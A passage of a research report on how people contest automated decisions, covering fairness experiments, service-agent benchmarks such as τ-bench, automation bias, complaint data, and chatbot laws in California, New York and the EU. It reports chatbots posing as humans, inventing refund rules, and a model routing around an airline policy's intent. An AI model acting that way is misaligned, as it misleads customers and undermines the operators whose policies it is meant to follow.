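A refusal in an experiment usually does the participant no harm and is over in minutes, after which they collect their payment. In a real dispute, people may have to try two or three times, and the repetition may anger them more than the first refusal. People in an unheated house also can't end the problem by closing a browser. Researchers couldn't ethically cut off people's heating to test whether they would rather hear about it from a person, so experiments on refusals offer little guidance on power cuts. A cold family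 probably cares more about when the power will return than about who tells them.

### A chance to object

In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley reported an experiment with 179 students who had to meet a target in a scheduling task. One group could give their views before the experimenter set the target, a second only afterwards, when it was too late to change it, and a third not at all. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure as fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who never spoke did. Feeling in control of the decision explained only part of the difference.

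The experiment supports the philosophers' view that people value being heard for its own sake. Companies could also use this finding to placate customers cheaply. A chatbot could refuse a refund and gain some goodwill by inviting the customer to explain how she feels about it, even if nobody reads her reply, but this wouldn't give her a way to contest the refusal.

The goodwill may not last. In experiments from 1979, Robert Folger and colleagues found that having a say could make people more dissatisfied if they learned that a peer also considered the result unfair. Customers who compare their refusals on Reddit are in a similar position. People may also judge in advance whether speaking up is worthwhile. In the two laboratory studies of *When Will Grievants Desire Voice?* (2000), the wish to speak varied with the characteristics of the authority hearing the grievance.

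Studies of appeals against algorithms have produced conflicting results. *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios, 2020) describes a large online experiment on social media moderation, in which participants faced an unfavourable decision and could appeal in various ways or not at all. Compared with having no appeal, none of the appeal designs made the decision seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or gave people a greater sense of control. In their written appeals, people also criticised the aims of moderation, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system, so a form that accepted only factual corrections would have excluded much of what they wanted to dispute.

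In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Mireia Yurrita and colleagues asked 267 people to judge an automated loan decision, and varied whether it came with an explanation, human oversight or a way to contest it. Being able to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, and an explanation made the information seem fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect.

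That last result appears to conflict with *What's the Appeal?* (2022), by Henrietta Lyons and colleagues, whose review of contestability listed the obstacles to a challenge. They showed people pairs of hypothetical review processes, asked which they preferred, and used the choices to estimate how much each feature mattered. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result. In a survey, participants also rated human review with participation as the fairest process, partly because they thought it offered the best chance of a favourable outcome.

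Perhaps applicants care more about having a reviewer consider their own objection than about having someone monitor the system for the lender. The conflict with the Facebook experiment is harder to explain. Users may have doubted that the platform would take any appeal seriously, or a loan decision may be better suited to a hearing than the deletion of a post.

All of these studies measured perceptions of fairness. An appeal process could correct 300 wrong refusals a month and still leave everyone as dissatisfied as before, or people could rate it highly even though it almost never changed a decision. To find out whether appeals correct wrong decisions, a company would have to offer them to some customers at random and have independent staff check the final decisions in both groups.

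### Service agents under test

Developers can test what an agent does when a customer argues, usually with another language model playing the customer. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built one of the best-known benchmarks of this kind, *τ-bench*, at Sierra, which sells service agents. The agent plays an employee of a shop or an airline. It has a written policy and tools for changing orders and bookings, and must deal with a simulated customer that has its own instructions. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

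Scoring is automatic. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the agent passes if the database ends up exactly as it should and its replies contain any information the task requires. Nobody judges whether the agent was polite or its reasons made sense.

Yao and colleagues also measured consistency. Suppose an agent attempts the same task n times and succeeds c times. The chance that k attempts, picked at random from those n, all succeeded is

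pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from c. The benchmark averages this over all tasks. A related measure, pass@k, gives the chance that at least one of the k attempts succeeded. If an agent handles a task correctly in six of eight attempts, its ordinary success rate is 75%. Its pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21%, and its pass@4 is 100%, because any four attempts must include a success.

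The gap between those figures shows how differently customers could fare. If the task is a valid refund, a customer who opens a new chat after each refusal will get her money within four tries. If four customers with the same claim each try only once, the chance that all four are paid is about one in five. To treat people equally, a company needs a high pass^k, because a high pass@k does not help a customer who gives up after the first chat.

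In 2024, the best agents, including one built on GPT-4o, completed fewer than half of the tasks, and pass^8 in the retail tasks was below 25%. Those scores are now out of date. A successor, τ²-bench, added technical support for phone customers, who have to change settings on their own devices while the agent guides them. *MUA-RL* (2025) calls this dual control. OpenAI reported a success rate of 96.7% on these telecoms tasks for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 98.7% for GPT-5.2 that December, which left later models almost no room to improve. Researchers still use the benchmark in research on training methods. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (October 2026) runs all three kinds of task with up to 30 turns each and reports both consistency measures.

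A near-perfect score shows that an agent can follow a policy in a long conversation, but not that a customer can contest the policy. According to *MUA-RL*, the designers of the original benchmark wrote every customer's instructions so that only one outcome is correct under the rules. If the boot dispute were a task and the written policy counted 30 days from the order, an agent persuaded by the customer's argument about late delivery would fail. This scoring suits a shop that wants to stop people talking their way into refunds, but it leaves out cases where the customer has a good argument and the rule is bad.

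When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it described a benchmark test that the model had failed. A simulated customer wanted to change a basic economy flight, which the airline's policy did not allow, and the expected response was a refusal. The model instead proposed upgrading the cabin, which the policy allowed, and then changing the flight, which the policy allowed for upgraded tickets. The benchmark marked this as wrong, though many customers would consider it excellent service. An airline might disagree if it had meant to prevent such changes but had worded its policy badly.

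Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues, in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the original airline tasks. In many of these tasks the right response is to refuse, and a refusal leaves the database unchanged, just as ignoring the customer does. The scoring therefore could not distinguish a reasoned refusal from no reply, though the two are very different for a customer who wants to dispute the decision.

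Another weakness is that the customers are simulated, and *Lost in Simulation* concludes that simulated customers are unreliable stand-ins for people when researchers evaluate agents. A simulated customer receives a clear statement of its goal, while a real customer may not know which fact matters and may mention the three weeks in transit only after several angry messages. The benchmarks are useful for finding agents that break a company's rules, but a company that also wants to find wrong refusals would need test cases in which the customer's objection ought to succeed, either by changing the decision or by reaching a person who can change it.

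### Whether a supervisor notices

When customers appeal, they point out the problem to an employee, but a supervisor is supposed to notice it unprompted. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge used examples from industrial process control to explain why people are bad at this.

Designers automate a task partly because they consider people unreliable, she wrote, but they leave people to do whatever the designers couldn't work out how to automate, including taking over when the machine fails. Operators who rarely control a plant by hand lose the skill they need most when something unusual happens. Even a highly motivated person can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Automatic controls can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, until the fault is too large to control.

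Bainbridge also argued that if engineers install a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, the person can't check each decision as it happens. At best, she can judge whether the result looks acceptable. ERCOT's staff were in this position with their five-minute dispatch program, in which data errors could go unnoticed for months. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

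Her argument could apply to service desks too. If a chatbot handles all the simple refunds, new employees never learn from them. Their first refund dispute may be one that the chatbot has already failed to resolve and that has infuriated the customer.

Experiments have since measured automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. Half of them also had a computer that announced when something needed attention. The researchers told these students that the computer was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right. When the computer failed to announce an event, students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When it recommended a wrong action that the gauges contradicted, students followed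 it about 65% of the time.

In a control room, an assistant that groups alarms could cause the first kind of error by leaving out an important alarm, and the second by proposing an unnecessary cut. If dispatchers behaved like these students and an assistant made 20 wrong proposals in a year, they would approve 13. The students had little training and nothing at stake, so dispatchers might approve far fewer.

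Expertise doesn't remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, about 80% of the radiologists' answers were correct, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20% right and the most experienced about 45%. A dispatcher facing a thousand alarms an hour can't take her time as the radiologists could, though she may have colleagues to consult and other measurements to compare.

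Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also tested airline pilots in a simulator (*Automation Bias*, 1998). Some pilots later remembered seeing evidence for the computer's warning that had not been there. This should worry anyone who expects a human supervisor to explain a decision afterwards. A dispatcher could honestly but mistakenly tell an inquiry that she had checked the reserves before cutting power to a neighbourhood. The inquiry would need a record of what was on her screen to verify her account.

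The evidence is mixed on whether holding people responsible for their decisions reduces errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that students made fewer errors when they expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The researchers had tried something similar with the pilots, and it made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but this is a correlation, and careful people may be more likely to feel accountable. Elish's warning about moral crumple zones also applies to a dispatcher who has no time to check.

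Training people with examples of automation failure looks more promising. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the computer make mistakes during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the others did, although the sample is too small to estimate how much such training would reduce accidents.

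Adding a person can also make decisions worse. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them when the AI was better. An employee who can see the carrier's delivery record has information that the shop's date check doesn't include, so her review is likely to be worthwhile. A dispatcher who sees only the assistant's summary has less information than the assistant, so her approval may delay the decision without improving it much.

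Students, pilots and radiologists are imperfect substitutes for grid dispatchers, who work in teams, train on simulators and have procedures for most emergencies. The European research project AI4REALNET is developing AI for the people who run electricity, railway and air traffic networks, and uses simulations of all three. Researchers could use this kind of simulator to test dispatchers directly. They could provide an assistant that is usually right but occasionally proposes cutting off a town's power when reserves are adequate, then count how many dispatchers check the reserves before approving the proposal. A utility could run the same test with its own staff before buying such an assistant, and show the results to its regulator.

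## Surveys, complaints and company figures

Experiments on a few hundred people at a time can't show how many customers are wrongly refused each year, or how many of them give up. Surveys, complaint records and companies' own statistics cover far more people, but most were designed to measure something else.

### How many companies use chatbots

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites an estimate that 80% of companies were using chatbots for customer service in 2025 or planning to. The figure comes from the blog of ChatMaxima, which sells chatbots, and it doesn't separate companies that used them from those that only planned to. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that only 20% of EU businesses with at least ten workers used any kind of AI in 2025, for any purpose. That figure may understate how often customers encounter chatbots, because it includes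 many small firms with little online customer service and may miss simple menu bots. Customers also deal disproportionately with large companies, where chatbots are probably more common.

Banking is better documented. The CFPB reported in 2023 that all ten of the largest US commercial banks used chatbots. It cited an estimate that over 98 million people had used one in 2022, and a forecast of 110.9 million for 2026. It described the 98 million as about 37% of the US population, but that number is about 29% of everyone in the country, so the percentage probably refers to adults. The estimate does not distinguish between people who checked a balance once and people who spent a week disputing a charge.

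A better measure is the share of service contacts that involve a chatbot. In a survey published by the research firm Gartner in June 2023, 8% of customers said their most recent contact involved one. Most service chatbots built on language models are newer than the survey, so the share is probably much higher now.

Figures for utilities' own service desks are scarcer and come mainly from the companies. Greg Jackson, chief executive of the British energy supplier Octopus Energy, said in May 2023 that AI was doing the work of 250 people in answering customers' emails. He said 80% of customers were satisfied with the AI's emails, compared with 65% for those written by trained staff. The comparison is encouraging, but the AI may have answered the easier emails. Because the tool drafts replies for employees, the figures also don't show how customers fare when a chatbot alone handles a billing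 dispute.

Customers can't supply the missing numbers because they often don't know whether they are dealing with a person or AI. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, writes in a paper on financial services that people typically can't identify when a company is using AI. For example, a Cursor user who thought "Sam" was an employee would have said in a survey that a person had misinformed him.

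### What customers tell surveys

The most quoted survey figures in California's debate come from a white paper by the polling company Ipsos. According to the committee, only 35% of the people surveyed thought chatbots solved their problems effectively, while 85% usually needed a human for that. Chatbots frustrated 77% of them, and 88% preferred to talk to a person. The committee does not describe the sample or give the exact questions. It dates the paper to 2024 in its text and to April 2025 in a footnote, but the link in that footnote leads to a folder from September 2023, so the answers may be about an older generation of chatbots.

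The CFPB's 2023 report cites similar results from another survey, in which 80% of people who had used a chatbot were left more frustrated and 78% then needed a human. That the surveys agree makes it more likely that dissatisfaction was widespread in those years. But these percentages don't measure how often chatbots fail. Someone who says she "usually" needs a human may remember two disputes that went badly and forget ten deliveries she tracked without trouble.

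Surveys are more informative when they ask about particular problems. In the same 2023 research, Gartner found that chatbots resolved 58% of returns and cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes. The survey covered 497 customers, so each kind of problem probably involved only a few dozen people, and the percentages are imprecise. The difference is still large enough to take seriously, and it makes sense because a return within the deadline needs a date check, whereas a customer disputing a bill thinks the company's records are wrong.

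In *Complaints about online platforms often go nowhere*, Tan (2026) reports on an Australian survey about digital services more generally. The Consumer Policy Research Centre found that, over the previous twelve months, four in five Australians ran into trouble with some digital service. Of the people who complained, two thirds came away dissatisfied. Dissatisfaction was highest over refunds that people believed they were owed, at 84%, followed by 83% among people who had no way to contact someone who could help.

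Both percentages cover only people who already had that problem, so they don't mean that 84% of refund requests fail. Some of these customers were probably not entitled to the refund. The survey also doesn't separate problems with chatbots from other problems, although the centre says many people who complained dealt with unhelpful or inaccurate chatbots. A company that publishes no phone number and ignores its email can be just as hard to reach even if it uses no AI.

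Human service desks disappointed many customers long before chatbots became common. The National Customer Rage Survey, which a consultancy runs with Arizona State University, has asked Americans about their complaints for two decades. In 2013, when service chatbots were rare, more than half of the people who had complained said they got nothing as a result. To blame automation for the Australian results, researchers would need an earlier survey with the same questions, or a comparison between similar companies with and without chatbots.

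### What people prefer and what they do

Asking people whether they prefer a person or a chatbot leaves out how long they would have to wait for each. If the choice were between a chatbot now and an employee after 40 minutes on hold, many of the 88% might take the chatbot, particularly for a simple problem. Others might wait because they expect the chatbot to fail. A survey could separate these groups by stating the waiting time and the problem in the question.

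People's behaviour can also depend on whether they know they are talking to a machine. Xueming Luo and colleagues tested this in *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), a field experiment in which a financial company made sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. A chatbot that didn't identify itself sold as much as the company's proficient employees and about four times as much as its inexperienced ones. When it identified itself at the start, purchases fell by almost 80%. A sales call differs from a refused refund because the customer can hang up, but the result shows that people can strongly dislike dealing with a machine even when it performs well.

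Companies could cite this as a reason not to disclose their chatbots, but what happened to the customers who believed Sam at Cursor is a good argument for disclosure.

### Why complaints are a poor count

The CFPB wrote in 2023 that complaints from the public increasingly described problems with chatbots. One cardholder whose payment was due that day wrote that the virtual assistant "kept sending me in circles", and expected a late fee and a mark on a good credit record. Another customer spent two weeks trying to reach a person because a mortgage company saw their credit report as frozen, although the automated line said it wasn't.

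These complaints show that the problem existed, but a few individual quotations can't show how common it was. Some of the complaints may not be about machines. In one, two "agents" in a bank's chat each promised the customer that the bank would open a dispute, and the customer was chatting with a third at the time of the complaint. Those agents may have been employees following a script, a practice the CFPB also criticised. The bureau's suggestion that automated systems may be less likely to waive fees has weaker support, because the source it cites is an article about software that sets rents.

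Erie Meyer, then the CFPB's chief technologist, acknowledged one limit in an interview for Marketplace's *For banking customers, AI chatbots may have trust issues* (2023). People who get a straight answer don't appear in the complaint database. Nor do most of the people who get a bad one. The number of complaints a regulator receives is roughly

C = N × u × r,

where N is the number of contacts with a company, u is the share that leave a problem unsolved and r is the share of those customers who complain to the regulator.

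Suppose a bank handles 100,000 contacts a month and leaves 5% of them unsolved, and 2% of those customers complain to the regulator. The regulator receives 100 complaints. The bank then introduces a chatbot that doubles the unsolved share to 10%, but it wears customers out so much that only 1% of those with unsolved problems complain. The regulator still receives 100 complaints, though twice as many people need help. If a newspaper then explains how to complain, a larger share of these customers do so, and the bank looks worse without having changed anything.

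Australia shows how small r can be. Tan reports that the country's telecommunications ombudsman received 1,780 complaints about online shops, marketplaces, search engines and social media from the start of 2023 to about August 2026, or roughly 500 a year. If four in five of Australia's roughly 21 million adults had a problem with a digital service, that is about one complaint for every 34,000 people with a problem. The ombudsman has no jurisdiction over these complaints, so most people had little reason to send one. Many of the problems were also small. The centre estimated that unresolved ones cost A$497 million a year, an average of less than A$30 per person affected.

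Tan also describes errors that produce no complaint. If an AI wrongly tells someone that she has no claim, she gives up and nobody learns of the mistake. This would happen to the boot buyer if she believed an invented rule that worn boots never qualify for a refund.

Some people do take a dispute to an outside reviewer. Appeals Centre Europe, which hears disputes with online platforms under EU law, has ruled on about 1,500 and overturned the platform's decision in more than three quarters of them, or more than 1,100 cases, according to Tan. Some of those were default rulings because the platform supplied nothing to review. People with strong cases are also more likely to appeal, so the figure doesn't mean that three quarters of all platform decisions are wrong.

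### Complaint records since 2023

The American complaint records have become harder to use. The CFPB received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, more than double the 3.2 million of 2024, according to *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026). The bureau blamed credit repair firms and social media influencers for abusing the system. If the bureau is right, much of the increase comes from that abuse rather than from companies treating customers worse. Researchers could still look for chatbot cases by reading the text of the complaints, as the CFPB did for its 2023 report.

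In August 2026 the bureau announced that it would stop publishing those written accounts, saying they give only one side (Berry (2026), in *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*). The objection is partly fair, since a complaint is an allegation, but a regulator could publish the company's reply beside it. Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database* adds that the bureau is also dropping its data visualisations, and consumer advocates expect any pattern of misconduct to become less visible to the public. Without the written accounts, an outsider can count complaints about credit cards but can't tell which began with a chatbot.

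Advocacy groups have gathered some of the evidence. When New York City proposed a rule against doom loops in October 2026, it cited new research by the campaign group Protect Borrowers and Columbia Law School's Center for Law and the Economy, according to Protect Borrowers' *NYC Proposes Rule Banning AI Chatbot Abuses* (2026). In March, Protect Borrowers had written to the CFPB about the credit card company Bilt, which uses AI agents for customer service. Cardholders alleged "doom-loops, detours, and dead-ends" after the launch of a new card (Protect Borrowers, 2026). Such complaints can help regulators decide where to look, but they can't establish what share of Bilt's customers got stuck, because people whose cards worked had no reason to contact a campaign group. Bilt's own logs would be a better source for that figure.

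Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* reports that New York's proposal would require companies to count contacts resolved without a transfer and contacts from customers who had already used the system in the previous 72 hours. The second number is a useful check on the first, since a customer who returns the next day probably wasn't helped. According to the article, the logs still wouldn't show whether an employee eventually corrected the charge.

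A simpler method would be to ask customers whether their problem was solved. A company with a high containment rate could pick 400 contacts at random that never reached an employee and phone the customers a week later. If 15% said their problem was unsolved, the true share would probably lie between about 11.5% and 18.5%, as long as nearly everyone answered. Customers who had given up in frustration might refuse the call, so the company should also check its own records to see whether each refund was due and whether it was paid.

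### Klarna's two announcements

Klarna, a Swedish firm that lets shoppers pay in instalments, has reported the most impressive company figures. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant, built with OpenAI, had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of all its customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time employees. It also reported that customers finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11, rated the assistant as highly as human staff, and came back with the same problem 25% less often. The assistant was available around the clock in more than 35 languages.

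Klarna's figure of 700 is an estimate of work, not a count of people dismissed, and the company's other figures aren't enough to check the assumptions behind it. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million chats would take about 420,000 hours. Seven hundred people working 160 hours a month would work 112,000 hours. The figures are consistent if each employee handled nearly four chats at once, which is possible in text chat, or if the 11 minutes included time spent waiting.

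The fall in repeat contacts is the most valuable of these claims because it is some evidence of whether problems were solved, though customers may also return less often because they have given up. Equal satisfaction scores are also hard to interpret if the assistant took the simple questions and passed the angry customers to human staff.

In the spring of 2025 Klarna began recruiting human agents again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered as a result. He wanted customers to know that they could always reach a person. Klarna kept expanding its chatbot, though many commentators took the new hiring as proof that it had failed. In November 2025 the company said that the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time employees and had saved it $60 million.

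After the reversal, Klarna's position was therefore that a chatbot should take most contacts and a person should be available to anyone who asks. For a customer with a dispute, the 2025 policy change probably mattered more than either headcount figure, if the new agents had the authority to reverse a decision. Klarna's announcements don't cover whether they had it, and the number of agents doesn't show it either.

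### Jobs in call centres

Call centres have not emptied, as they would have if many companies had done what Klarna described in 2024. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that global call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline ended more than a decade of growth, started in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that chatbots caused it. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who changed jobs moved to other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay.

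A fall of 5.3% leaves nearly 19 of every 20 jobs in place, so most of the people who handled customers' disputes are still employed somewhere. But the total doesn't measure whether customers can reach them. A company might keep all its staff but use a chatbot that makes them hard to reach, or cut a fifth of them and answer the phone faster because the chatbot now handles password resets.

### Where automation helps

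Some of the best measurements concern AI that helps employees rather than replacing them. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 support agents at a software company that was introducing an AI assistant to suggest replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the least experienced gained the most. Customers wrote in a more positive tone and asked for a manager less often. The company gave agents the tool at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who didn't yet. This makes the evidence much stronger than a single company's before-and-after figures.

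Customers could still argue with a person, and the better tone suggests that they asked for a manager less often because they had less to dispute. Fewer requests would be a bad sign if the tool had made managers harder to reach.

Speed also matters to people with a valid complaint. A customer who finds a wrong charge at 2 a.m. may prefer to report it immediately, and a chatbot that reliably opens a case can record the time and details. Tan gives an example from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decided Jake Moffatt's claim against Air Canada. The tribunal has a rule-based chatbot that asks people set questions about their dispute and gives them relevant information before a human decision-maker becomes involved. A shop could build a similar chatbot to help customers contest its refusals.

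### Disputes with utilities

Utilities publish more about their failures than shops do, mostly because regulators require it. The US Energy Information Administration calculated that US electricity customers went without power for an average of 11 hours in 2024, about twice the annual average of the previous decade, mainly because of hurricanes. There is no comparable figure for the time Americans spent trying and failing to reach a shop's customer service.

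Disputes are harder to compare. In Britain, the rules for energy suppliers define a complaint as any expression of dissatisfaction that calls for a response, and Ofgem publishes complaint rates by supplier. New York's utility regulator publishes similar rates for each company per 100,000 customers. Households can use these figures to compare utilities, but a utility that records complaints conscientiously may look worse than one that doesn't, and a chatbot could lower the official rate by failing to classify an angry message as a complaint.

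Complaint rates also don't usually separate out the decisions most relevant to this report. A complaint about a bill that an employee mistyped and one about a remote disconnection may both count as billing. In Britain's prepayment scandal, Citizens Advice estimated that suppliers forced about 600,000 people onto prepayment in 2022, and eight suppliers compensated roughly 40,000 customers. The ratio of these figures, about 7%, is not a meaningful error rate, because the estimate includes remote switches and British Gas customers and the compensation figure excludes both.

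There are hardly any figures on how often people contest load shedding. Regulators know how many megawatts a utility cut and for how long, but if a resident phones to ask why her street lost power before the next one did, the utility will probably record her call as an outage report.

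## Legal texts: rights to a person, a reason and an appeal

How a company records a complaint matters less if the law obliges the company to deal with it. A person who disputes an automated decision may want to speak to a human, learn the reason, or have somebody decide again. Legislators often grant a right to one of these without the others. The customer with the broken boot can get her $80 only if the shop reconsiders its refusal. The shop could instead connect her to an employee who knows nothing about the refusal, or explain it perfectly and decline to look at it again.

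### California: a person within 15 minutes

California's AB 1609, on access to human agents, became law on 28 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers private businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue across the United States. During regular hours, such a company must give customers a simple way to ask for an employee, such as a menu option or a spoken request, wherever it offers customer service. It must then make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes, or give them an appointment within one business day. After that, it must try not to keep them on hold for more than 15 minutes at a time or an hour in total. It also may not present a chatbot as a human. That rule would have helped the Cursor customers who believed "Sam".

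Suppose the boot shop is large enough for the law to apply. The customer asks for a person at 2 p.m., and an employee answers at 2:10, looks at the order date and refuses the refund again. The shop has complied with the law, even if the employee doesn't know why the program refused and has no authority to pay. If the customer asks for a supervisor, her wait counts towards the hour, but she has no right to reach one. AB 1609 guarantees her only a conversation, but that may still help, because she can mention the three weeks in transit to someone who might see why they matter.

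Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so customers can't sue under it. A company faces a penalty of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. If a court counted every late connection separately, the penalties for 1,000 of them could reach almost $10 million, or 2% of annual revenue for the smallest companies covered. But a company meets the good-faith test if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" intended to achieve compliance. A company that staffed its phones sensibly but still kept people waiting 40 minutes on an unusually busy day would probably owe nothing.

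The law exempts telephone and water services that comply with the state regulator's own service rules, but not electricity or gas, although official summaries of earlier versions might have suggested that electricity companies were exempt. California's large investor-owned electricity companies must therefore give customers access to a person, while city-owned ones probably fall outside a law about private businesses. The family in the warm house could use this right, but perhaps not on the day they most need it, since the law excuses a company that can't comply because of a grid emergency or a public safety power shutoff, in which a utility turns off lines to prevent wildfires.

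### The objections and the amendments

The bill was much stricter in March 2026. CalChamber's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), an April letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups, called its time limits infeasible. The letter gave the example of a caller who claims to be a dead customer's executor and wants to transfer a pension. The company has to verify the death, the caller's identity and the legal documents, and an employee rushing to meet the limit might hand the money to a fraudster. The groups also asked whether a company could be fined for leaving five customers on hold for a second too long. In June, CalChamber added that utilities need to answer emergency calls before routine ones.

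Legislators accepted many of these points, as a comparison with the enacted text shows.

| Objection from business groups | What the law now provides |
|---|---|
| Five minutes is too short to reach a person | 15 minutes or an appointment, and a good-faith effort is enough |
| Holds of at most five minutes, and ten in total, would rush employees | 15 minutes at a time and an hour in total, again with a good-faith effort |
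| Companies would have to open telephone lines | A company without a telephone line need not start one if it offers another prompt route to a person |
| The duty would run from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. in an unclear time zone | The company's own regular business hours apply |
| Companies couldn't tell which callers counted as Californian | The address on the account decides |
| The exemption for emergencies was too narrow | It includes any unforeseen event beyond the company's reasonable control |
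| Penalties should be $2,500 and then $5,000, after a chance to correct the problem | $5,000 and then $10,000, with no such chance |

The June letter also asked whether reaching any live employee was enough, or whether the employee had to be able to resolve the problem. This was the letter's most important question for a customer who wants to contest a decision. Legislators didn't answer it directly, but their broad definition of an agent suggests that any live employee is enough.

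The longer limit may also deter some callers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) cites a company's survey of 594 consumers, 81% of whom would rather wait at least a minute for a person than deal with an AI assistant immediately. Only 16% of that group, or about 13% of everyone surveyed, would wait 11 minutes or more. People with $80 at stake may wait longer than the respondents said they would, but if they don't, many will hang up within the time the law allows.

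*California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), a comment on the March version by the free-market think tank Reason Foundation, objected that companies use chatbots partly because demand fluctuates, and that fixed limits would make them hire for the busiest hour. The foundation also noted that the bill didn't require companies to log response times, so the attorney general would have to prove repeated violations from customers' complaints alone. Legislators later made prosecution easier by removing the need to prove a pattern of violations. But they never added a logging duty, and they deleted a requirement that companies have a process for handling complaints about failing to reach a person. Prosecutors may be able to demand whatever call records a company keeps.

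The foundation would have preferred a standard based on whether customers get their problems resolved, by a human or a machine, which is closer to what the boot buyer wants. But it is hard to decide who should judge whether a problem has been resolved. Software suppliers already count some cases as resolved when the customer leaves without saying anything, and a customer who gets a well-reasoned refusal may insist that nothing has been resolved. To work, the standard would need an outside check on a sample of disputes, which none of the amendments provided.

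### New York City's proposal

On 20 October 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed its rule against doom loops. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) reports that the rule would apply to any company doing business in the city whose customer service communication comes wholly or almost wholly from technology. That includes telephone menus, which are far older than language models. *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*, a summary by the law firm Ashurst Perkins Coie, adds that failing to tell people at the start that they aren't dealing with a human would be a deceptive trade practice.

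Chatbots Behaving Badly describes a rule that would let a customer join a queue for a person in a single step, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent", and get an estimated waiting time. If nobody was available or the queue was unreasonably long, the company could offer one of seven alternatives, including an email address, a contact form or a callback by a stated time. Some of these alternatives are weak, since an email address may lead to a mailbox that nobody reads. If the company offered no way at all to reach a person, the city would presume that it was breaking the rule unless it proved otherwise.

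The city would go further than California in regulating what chatbots tell people. It would bar companies that promise customer service from repeatedly and unreasonably answering customers with irrelevant or wrong information. The shop could break this provision if its chatbot kept repeating an invented rule that worn boots never qualify for a refund, but not by accurately stating its harsh 30-day rule. Fines, paid to the city, would be $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 after that. Companies would also owe restitution to the people they harmed, which matters more to customers than the fines.

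Another clause would prevent companies from using their reliance on technology as a defence against any rule the department enforces. Air Canada tried a similar defence in *Moffatt* and lost, but under this clause a New York customer would no longer have to rely on a judge reaching the same conclusion.

The rule is still a proposal. The department scheduled a hearing for 19 November, and City of New York's *Rulemaking process flowchart* shows that an adopted rule normally takes effect 30 days after publication, so this one is unlikely to apply before late December. Sundaram reports that companies would also get a transition period. Two weeks before publishing the proposal, the city announced a separate plan for a law that would let residents themselves sue over unfair business practices (NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani to Introduce POWER Act Allowing New Yorkers to Sue* (2026)). If both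 passed, a customer stuck in a doom loop might be able to sue without waiting for the department to act.

Spain adopted a broader customer service law in December 2025 and gave companies a year to adapt. It covers electricity companies as well as large businesses, entitles callers to speak to a person, and generally requires a reply to complaints within 15 working days. California's AB 1609 requires companies to answer the phone but not to reply to complaints.

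### A human for people buying financial services

Directive 2023/2673 gives EU consumers a right to human intervention when they buy financial services at a distance, such as insurance through an app. Countries had to apply it from 19 June 2026. If the seller uses online tools such as a chatbot or an automated adviser, the consumer can ask for a person before signing the contract, and in justified cases afterwards. The person must speak the language the seller used for its information about the contract.

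This right exists so that someone can explain the product. It doesn't oblige the company to reconsider if it refuses to insure the customer or pay a claim. It also wouldn't help the boot buyer or the family with the thermostat, since neither is buying a financial service.

A person refused a loan in the EU has stronger rights. Under the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which countries had to apply from 20 November 2026, a lender that uses automated processing to assess a consumer must give her a clear explanation on request. She can also state her view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. One article of the directive therefore covers a person, a reason and an appeal, but it applies only to credit.

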